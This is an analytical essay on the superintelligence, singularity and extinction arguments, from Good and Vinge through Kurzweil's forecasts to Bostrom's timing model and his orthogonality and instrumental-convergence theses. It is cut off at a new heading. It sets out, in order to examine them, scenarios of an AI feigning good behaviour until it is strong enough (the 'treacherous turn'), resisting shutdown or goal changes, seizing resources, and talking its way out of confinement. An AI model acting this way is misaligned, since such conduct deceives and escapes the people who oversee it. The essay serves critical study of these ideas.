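# Superintelligence, the singularity and human extinction: the arguments, the critics and the difference from forecasting

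## What superintelligence, singularity and extinction claims say, and where they came from

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have claimed that people will build such an intellect, most likely as a computer system, and that it will transform, replace or wipe out humanity. The best-known recent authors on the subject are Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They disagree on many points, and some critics think the whole subject is misconceived.

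Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though writers define it differently. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each round of improvement makes the next faster or larger. The singularity is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or strange to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and a posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

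AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, the intelligence explosion and the singularity are events, transhumanism is a moral outlook, and existential risk is a category of danger. People who use one of these terms often mean to assert two or three of the other ideas too, partly because the ideas developed together.

### From Huxley to Bostrom

The English biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, not just through exceptional individuals. He thought that most people lived far below their capacities and that humanity now steered evolution on Earth, whether it wanted to or not. The means he proposed were education, a better social environment, a policy to slow population growth, and techniques of "spiritual development". He did not mention thinking machines.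 Although his formula was "man remaining man, but transcending himself", he expected a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking Man's.

The word "singularity" appeared a year later in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his late friend, one of the founders of computing. In one sentence, Ulam describes a conversation about accelerating technology, in which change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam's account of the conversation covers technology and ways of life in general but does not mention machine intelligence. A page later, he recalls that after the Second World War von Neumann wrongly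 thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely.

Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that machines would outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. It credits the British statistician I. J. Good with first describing an intelligence explosion, in 1959. Good left open at that time whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

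The most quoted version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make. The argument is valid for the first step of improvement. The conclusion that the steps continue and grow needs a further premise about how hard each improvement is compared with the one before, and Good took this to be beyond question.

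Good added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the next sentences, reproduced in *Good 1964* on the blog flyingpenguin, he finds it curious that so few people outside science fiction make this point. Some later readers have dropped the condition altogether. For example, the quotation page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, ends the passage just before it, which makes a guarded statement sound cheerful. Good's paper, the founding text of the intelligence explosion, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and it raises the danger in a subordinate clause.

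Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk given at a NASA-sponsored symposium, defined the Singularity by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge listed four ways this could happen: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could become so close that their users would count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. He thought that without superhuman intelligence, technical progress would bring only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed.

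Vinge argued by analogy that superintelligence would bring a break and not merely faster progress. Natural selection is slow because changes have to be tried out in living animals. People can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster than we do would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, and our models of the future would then fail. Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superintelligence: "weak superhumanity," a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity," a different sort of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, because a dog's mind run very fast would probably not reach a human insight even after a thousand years of living as a dog.

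Vinge did not believe that the machine Good described would stay docile. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its masters would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, which competition would favour. Vinge based these conjectures on analogy and incentives, without a model or data, but a great deal of later writing about AI risk starts from them.

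He was less certain about the rest than his reputation suggests. Physical extinction was one possible outcome, and in his view perhaps not the most frightening. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. And the thing might not happen at all: the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot think, or single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, in which case the growth of computing power would level off first. The bibliography on his website, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

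In the 1990s a Californian group, the Extropians, built a movement on these ideas. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described a lifestyle as well as a philosophy, with T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), their president, Max More, wrote that transhumanism shares humanism's respect for reason and humanity but urges people past "the merely human stage of evolution". Huxley had wanted man to remain man, but More wanted his readers to become posthuman. They would live longer, augment their brains, transfer their personalities out of their biological bodies ("uploading") and finally merge with intelligent technology, all under free markets and with as little government as possible. More wrote that only "some of us" expected a Singularity. He dismissed environmentalists as prophets of doom.

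The pessimists came partly from the same circle. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and others argued over Vinge's idea for about two weeks on the Extropians' email list (*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). Vinge took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the most insistent advocate of the view that superintelligence will kill everyone.

The language for that view came from Bostrom, then at Yale, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) graded risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom uses a subjective notion of probability, so a risk can count as existential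 even if it later proves impossible. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics makes that impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could yet be sure.

He then sorted the disasters into four types:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or intent.
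- Crunches: human life goes on, but can never develop into posthumanity. A stable world government that halts technology would do it.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because one uploaded mind has improved itself past everyone else and rules.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses the things people value.

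Only a bang need involve extinction. More surprising is the crunch. A humanity that stayed healthy, peaceful and unenhanced until the sun burned out would have suffered an existential disaster by this reckoning, because it never became posthuman. The definition therefore has a transhumanist judgement of value inside it, and a reader who doesn't share that judgement can care a great deal about extinction while rejecting part of what Bostrom puts under the same name. (He thought a crunch much less probable than a bang.)

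Bostrom's 2002 definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would presumably include a machine that outlived its makers. He nonetheless classes a superintelligence that annihilates humankind under "bangs". Later writers disagree about whether a capable successor would make up for the loss of humanity, and the 2002 definition does not settle the question.

### Accepting one claim without the others

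The claims are separate, and a person can accept one and reject another, but some authors treat the terms as interchangeable. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) says that later writers called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use both names for a single chain of events that leads from human-level AI to something far beyond it.

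Someone can expect AGI but doubt superintelligence if they think the methods that reach human level will stall there. Vinge saw "little doubt" that more intelligent machines would follow human-equivalent ones shortly, but that is a further claim that needs its own support. Superintelligence could also arrive without a singularity if people built it over many decades, with each improvement harder than the last, while institutions adapted. A singularity need not involve AI, since two of Vinge's four routes to it enhance human intelligence, and it need not end in extinction, since in his best case people survive as something greater. Extinction could happen without any of these developments, and Bostrom's list of "bangs" includes nuclear war, an engineered virus and an asteroid. Superintelligence could also be lethal without an intelligence explosion, since a machine that took fifty years to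 build might still have the wrong goals.

The separation matters for how much a person ought to believe. Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance to AGI, then 70 per cent to superintelligence given AGI, 70 per cent to an explosion given that, and 70 per cent to extinction given the explosion. Each step looks likely, yet the probability of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. (The numbers are only an illustration, and other routes to extinction would add to the total.)

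As these terms have become popular, more people have used them loosely. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is closer to the idea in the conversation Ulam remembered than to Vinge's event, which required greater-than-human minds and a break that nobody could see past.

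### Definitions, conditionals, scenarios and forecasts

Evidence bears on the statements in this literature in different ways, depending on what kind of statement each is.

Some of these claims are definitions. Good, for example, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. A critic may call a definition vague or useless, or say that nothing could satisfy it, but no experiment will show it to be false, because it asserts nothing about the world.

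Other claims, such as Good's about an intelligence explosion, are conditional: if X is built, Y follows. Good's claim could be true even if nobody ever builds the machine. Critics therefore have to argue that building it would not necessarily cause an explosion, for example because better designers run into harder design problems.

A scenario is a connected story of how events could go. Bostrom imagines that people give a superintelligence a mathematical problem and that it obeys by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The story illustrates how a powerful machine could pursue a badly chosen goal, and no probability is needed to illustrate this. People can easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one, and Bostrom warned that films and novels may lead them to overestimate the risk of disasters that make good plots and underestimate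 the risk of dull ones.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by some date, with some probability. Good forecasts also include a rule for deciding whether it did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike most such statements, his includes dates, but he gave no probability and no test for whether a machine had reached that level, so two honest people could disagree in 2031 about whether he was right.

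One text often contains several of these kinds of claim. Vinge quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, his conditional claim that building one would lead to an intelligence explosion, and his forecast that one would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which refuted the forecast but did not affect the conditional claim. Citing the failed forecast as evidence against an intelligence explosion, or the neatness of the argument as evidence for an early date, confuses the two kinds of claim.

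### Five positions

Writers on the subject hold, roughly, one of five views, though some hold more than one at once.

- Fulfilment. Greater-than-human intelligence is humanity's next stage, and people should merge with it or become it. More and the transhumanists hold this.
- Extinction. A superintelligence would probably not share human aims and could kill everyone in pursuit of its own. Bostrom set out the argument at length, and Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold it in the starkest form.
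- Open choice. The technology permits very different futures, good and terrible, and people still have time to decide which they want. This is Tegmark's view.
- Displacement. Humans survive, but lose their economic use and their authority to systems that decide better than they do, or seem to. Harari is the main author here, and nothing in his account requires a machine that wants anything.
- Rejection. The framing itself is at fault, because intelligence is not a single quantity that can run away, or because the talk of salvation and doom is religion in technical dress, or because it draws attention from harms that AI does now. These critics need not agree with each other, and several of them think AI quite dangerous enough without a superintelligence.

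## The transhumanist view: merging with machines as humanity's next stage

The transhumanist hope of merging with machines starts from ordinary values. Most people want to stay alive and healthy and to understand more of the world, and they want the same for their friends and children. Biology limits all of this, because the body wears out in about eighty years and the skull limits the size of the brain. Medicine and education already push against these limits, and hardly anyone objects. Transhumanists ask why people should stop at the limits evolution set, and they expect intelligent machines to help people go further. If human minds can move into better hardware, machines that outthink today's humans need not replace humanity, because some of those machines would be people.

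The transhumanist view depends on a factual claim, that humans could merge with machines fairly soon, and a moral claim, that doing so would be good. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil are the main proponents of the first claim, and Bostrom of the second.

### Moravec: machines as heirs, and how to join them

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), presented intelligent machines as humanity's "artificial progeny". *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, begins by tracing evolution from genes to nervous systems that learn, and then to culture, which passes on discoveries without changes to the body. Moravec expected machines to carry culture next and, once they matched human minds, to design smarter successors, continuing the inheritance without DNA.

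Moravec estimated the date from the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, each carrying roughly ten results a second. Vision programs needed at least 100 computer instructions for each result, so he treated the retina as equivalent to a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. The factor of 10,000 was a compromise between the brain's number of neurons (1,000 times the retina's) and its volume (100,000 times). Computing had become 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

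Moravec did not want to stand by while machines explained their discoveries in baby-talk, so he proposed an operation to move a human mind into a machine. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, since a superhuman made of protein would be a second-rate robot. In the operation, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of brain and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the redundant tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one. The procedure assumes that a mind depends on a pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out.

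Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, lets readers treat mind transfer as a thought experiment but calls it a real and highly desirable possibility. A transferred mind could run a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and travel by laser beam. It could also merge memories with other minds. Moravec expects that people would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, so an operation meant to save the individual would end up dissolving individuals into one another.

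### Whether the copy is the same person

A sceptic will object that the surgeon has killed the patient and built a convincing replica. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects mind transfer to work, but he raises this objection himself in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He first argues that a person must be a pattern, because the body constantly replaces its particles, as a stream keeps its shape while the water runs through. He then imagines that someone scans him in his sleep, builds a new Ray from the scan, and tells the old Ray that nobody needs his brain any more. The old Ray would reasonably object, even though the new one has the right pattern.

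Gradual replacement seems to avoid the problem, since there is only ever one Kurzweil and his friends notice nothing. But he points out that the result is the same as copying him and then destroying the original, so the gradual method may kill him too, only less noticeably. Ordinary metabolism also replaces him bit by bit, however, and he leaves the puzzle open.

The step from "same result" to "same event" is doubtful. In the gradual case two Rays never exist side by side, and philosophers disagree about whether that history matters. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what people should care about, and that a future mind with the right psychological links to one's own is about as good as survival. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to fear the scanner. Moravec's button won't persuade people who reject Parfit's view, because it only compares signals,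 and a replica would also report that it felt no difference.

Much of the transhumanist programme does not require copying, however. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a treatment that stops his ageing overnight, and he would not fear that its success would end his existence. Greater intelligence is a harder case. He thinks identity is safest if the changes are gradual, the person chooses each one freely, and old memories, abilities and relationships survive. Children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody considers that death. This argument defends enhancement well but gives little support to destructive scanning, and Moravec's pooled memories would probably fail Bostrom's conditions.

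### Kurzweil's law, step by step

Kurzweil's argument for an early date begins with feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate itself rises. Each technology follows an S-curve (slow, then fast, then flat), but when one flattens, another takes over and overall growth continues.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his line bent upwards because the growth rate was itself rising. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.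 Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

Critics compared the growth of computing to that of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil replied that the growth depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which are relatively unbounded, and that physical limits on computation are more than a century away. His reply makes a successor to each computing technology likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the successor will arrive on time, and the record he relied on consisted of four changeovers in one industry.

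Kurzweil's model has two basic equations. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together they give dW/dt = kW, which is exponential growth. If spending N also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The final formula he prints has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his equations yield the "double exponential" he describes.) The result depends heavily on the first equation, which assumes that each addition to knowledge raises computing power by as much as the last one did. This is close to the premise Good took for granted about his ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, on the grounds that separate innovations multiply each other's effects.

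Kurzweil's fitted curve rises from 0.00001 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second). On his curve, $1,000 buys that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the first date moves by only about three years. The date depends far more on the curve's upward bend, which means that the growth rate itself increases. Moravec saw a steady 1,000-fold gain every twenty years in a similar chart. Starting from Kurzweil's figure for 2000, that rate reaches one brain per $1,000 in about 2046.

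Kurzweil added that hardware would not be enough, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) combined the two forecasts and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation. Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045. By then, he expected, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of all human brains, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so one year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. The projected curve has no sudden jump at 2045, and Kurzweil had written that growth stays finite throughout. He picked a threshold that seemed large enough to call a singularity, and a different multiple would have given a different year.

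Moravec predicted nearly the same date. In his 1995 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he said robots would surpass humanity in mind and body in about fifty years, after four generations of a decade each. Both men relied on the falling cost of computing, so their agreement adds little evidence for the date.

Kurzweil's method should be judged separately from his forecasting record, and it is weakest where he extends it to all of history. He lists milestones such as cells, the Cambrian explosion, *Homo sapiens*, the wheel and the web, notes that the gaps between them shrink, and infers that the rate of progress now doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (This counts the first decade as 20 years, the next as 40, and so on up to 10,240.) But progress can't be measured directly, and somebody has to choose the milestones.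 People know more about recent events and group distant ones together. A writer in 1900 would have listed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, and concluded that history was speeding up towards 1900.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists of key events from different sources, and all of them showed the acceleration. This fairly answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it doesn't remove the bias toward recent events, since the compilers all looked back from roughly the same present. The computing chart is less affected because speed and price are measurable, although he did choose "famous" machines.

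### Death as a harm

Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) argues that people should want the technology if it works. In the fable, a dragon that stands for ageing demands thousands of human lives every day. The kingdom cannot kill the dragon, so it organises railways to deliver the victims, and wise men explain that the dragon gives life its meaning. When engineers design a weapon to kill it, the authorities delay. The weapon works, and the king realises how many people died because he started late. Bostrom's point is that people consoled themselves about death when they could do nothing about it, and then mistook the consolation for a reason to accept it.

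Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007), in which a happy posthuman writes to present-day humans, calls death "a multitude of assassins" and says eighty years is too short even to get started. In *Transhumanist Values*, he asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they had stayed healthy, but admits that they might have turned into rigid old grumps.

Bostrom's 2008 essay is more careful. He counts someone as posthuman if they have at least one greatly enhanced capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion). He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from at least one way of becoming posthuman. He grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched.

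Much of Bostrom's evidence comes from what people already value. In one survey, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but when a later question asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom suspects that most people who say they don't want a longer life would change their minds if they were offered a pill that provided it. He may be right, but answers that change so much with the wording are weak evidence for either view.

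He also compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its valley. The land beyond is vast, so it probably holds something valuable. The range of possible posthuman lives is likewise far larger than the human range, which is a reason to explore it. But its size is a poor guide to which direction to take, because a larger range also has room for more terrible lives.

### What people would live for

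If machines did everything better than people, people might live long lives with nothing to do. Bostrom took up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that the dangers are past and technology is about as good as it can get. Losing paid work is the shallow version of the problem, since people could still garden, exercise or bring up children. In the deep version, those activities lose their practical point too, because a pill would make you fit and a machine would look after your child better than you can.

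Bostrom thinks people would still have pleasure and rich experiences, such as the appreciation of beauty. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that forbid shortcuts, as players do in a game. Some purposes would still need a particular person's own effort, because a tradition or a friend calls for it and a machine's work would not count.

How much this consoles readers depends on what they want from a purpose. Someone who needs to be useful will find games a poor substitute, and Bostrom does not claim that every kind of meaning would survive. But many retired people and most children already live well without being economically necessary.

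### Ageing weighed against extinction

The fable leaves out the possibility that the weapon kills everyone, which Bostrom (2026) considers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

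In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. The threshold is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

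The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Each year of delay costs the lives of those who die in it and gives researchers time to make the system safer. Suppose they cut the risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years |

His equations imply that waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which risk declines (about 0.105). With these values, a planner who followed the model would wait for years and then launch despite a roughly 19 per cent chance of killing everyone alive.

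The best launch date changes sharply under other assumptions. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, it is to wait 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, it is to launch at once again. Bostrom then adds stages to the model. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then test it. In many versions of the model, it is therefore best to hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or never end.

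The surgery comparison is flawed because a heart patient consents to the operation, while a launch would risk the lives of billions of people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom recognises that interests conflict and that the old, sick and poor should prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable, but he doesn't ask who has the right to decide for everyone else.

A larger reservation is that the paper counts only people now alive. Extinction would also rule out all later generations, which makes a 19 per cent chance of it look much worse than if the only loss were a few decades of life for each person now alive. Bostrom chose the narrower view deliberately and left the wider one for later work. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted for discussion opens with a warning that other important factors affect the best date. In that version he also calls it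 "plausible" that individuals would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, whereas in the paper he calls this "clear". "Plausible" is the better word, because he allows that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait but never estimates how likely they are.

Bostrom explicitly declines to draw a policy from the paper, but Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, summarised it under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

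### Who would get the benefits

Transhumanists usually respond to worries about inequality by arguing that prices will fall. If computing gets cheaper as fast as Kurzweil thinks, treatments that depend on it should get cheaper too. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) also argues that enhancement should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over which technologies to use on themselves.

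Neither answer settles much. A cheap product can still have an owner who restricts it, and those who enhance themselves first might write the rules for everyone else. The principle describes a good outcome but not who would bring it about. Bostrom's 2008 essay sets social consequences aside. That is reasonable in a paper about whether posthuman life is worth having, but it leaves the social question open.

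It matters most for the timing argument, which assumes that longer life reaches everyone. Suppose only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and the others keep their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and by Bostrom's simple test a risk of up to 77 per cent still looks acceptable. But any risk shortens the expected lives of the nine in ten who gain nothing.

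## Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares: the argument from superintelligence to extinction

Bostrom's timing model takes the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone as an input and leaves open why it would kill anyone. He had given his answer twelve years earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Nobody in the book's argument has to build a cruel machine, or even a careless one by ordinary standards. In outline, Bostrom argues that:

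1. People can build a machine superintelligence.
2. The first one may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it from reshaping the world.
3. Its goals need not be humane, because great intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources, stay in operation and resist changes to the goal (the instrumental convergence thesis).
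5. Good behaviour while the machine is weak does not show that its goals are good, because a machine with bad goals would also behave well until it was strong enough to win. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn.

In a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, meaning what happens unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Quillette's critical essay *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* gives his answer as "very likely", which is stronger than his own wording.

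The case for the first premise is partly physical. *The Problem* (2024) is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads. It points out that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains. By contrast, a company can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. More computing power need not mean more intelligence, and whether a runaway increase in intelligence is possible is a separate dispute.

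Whether the leading system gains a decisive advantage depends on how fast it improves, because slow improvement gives its rivals time to catch up. If several systems reached superintelligence together, they might prevent any one of them from taking over, but this would protect humans only if some of the systems cared about humans. How a superintelligence would use its lead also depends on its goals. In 1945 only the United States had atomic weapons, and Quillette's essay notes that it could perhaps have conquered the world under a Genghis Khan but did not under an elected president.

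### Why intelligence would not bring kindness

Bostrom (2012) worked out the two theses about goals in *The Superintelligent Will*, before the book appeared. He begins by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their minds seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. People who have only met human minds tend to assume that any clever being will want roughly what humans want. Evolution gave animals an interest in food, safety and offspring. An artificial mind has no such history, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

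Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any purpose. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" here means independent. Quillette's essay glosses it as "at variance with", a common misreading that makes the thesis a claim about hostility. Under the thesis, a kind superintelligence is just as possible as a murderous one. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* concludes that people could build a nice AI, but that if they botch the attempt, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own.

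The best objection is that moral insight might come with intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed a Kantian version of this objection in a 2010 paper on the singularity. If reason itself requires morality, a machine that reasons better than people should also behave better, and an intelligence explosion would make machines far more moral. The objection assumes that a good enough reasoner can discover moral truths, as it discovers theorems, and that seeing that something is wrong motivates the reasoner not to do it.

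Bostrom replies that the danger would remain even if both assumptions were true. He borrows a character from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Even if he is, he could still be superb at planning. A machine could likewise plan superbly and lack whatever other ability a full grasp of morality requires. Bostrom adds that even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire could override them.

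This reply shows that a brilliant and amoral planner is possible, but not that one is likely. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in a similar way in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing only that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that one defence of the thesis goes from the claim that strange motives are conceivable straight to the conclusion that nobody can rely on a superintelligence to be moral. But people rely on many things that could conceivably fail, such as the sunrise. The complaint is fair, and Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not settle what would be easy to build.

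Bostrom only wants to stop people from assuming that a wise machine will be a good one, so it is nearly enough for him to show that it might not be. An argument that extinction is nearly certain requires much more.

### What the paperclip example proves

A machine with a strange goal might still leave people alone. Bostrom's second thesis is a reason to doubt it. Some objectives are useful for almost any goal, so anyone can predict that a capable agent will probably pursue them without knowing what it ultimately wants. Bostrom describes five:

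- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- Keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would work towards those.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better thinking usually leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent wants.
- Resources, because matter and energy can serve nearly any project.

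None of this requires a fear of death or a lust for power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called similar tendencies "AI drives", a term Bostrom dislikes because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to file them.

The paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, combines the two theses. It can be brilliant even though its goal is silly. It would also have reason to harm humans without any malice, because human bodies and the farmland that feeds them consist of matter that could become paperclips, and because humans might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky makes the same point in an interview quoted in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, saying that people who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap stood are not trying to kill ants.

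The example shows only that pursuing a goal can be lethal even when the goal itself is harmless. It does not prove that every goal leads to conquest. It is a scenario, not a forecast, so the fact that no company would build such a machine is not an objection to it.

Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine uses. Bostrom considers a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine continues as long as checking doesn't set back its goal and no other action would serve the goal better. A designer could include a penalty for effort in the goal, so the example shows the risk of specifying a goal carelessly but does not show that modest goals are impossible.

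Bostrom qualifies the thesis in other ways. An agent may change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust. It may prefer to know less if acquiring knowledge takes too many resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock for life. Unlimited expansion makes sense only for an agent that can expand using few resources and has no serious rivals, and he admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents would change the reasoning.

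The last condition, that the machine has a decisive advantage, matters more than the others. People and companies also have reasons to acquire resources, but most of them trade instead of killing their neighbours, partly because the neighbours could fight back and the police and courts could punish them. A machine among equals might trade too. Bostrom can reply that a decisive advantage removes this restraint. But then instrumental convergence leads to extinction only if the machine has such an advantage, and anyone who doubts that it would should expect much milder behaviour from it.

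### Why good behaviour would be weak evidence

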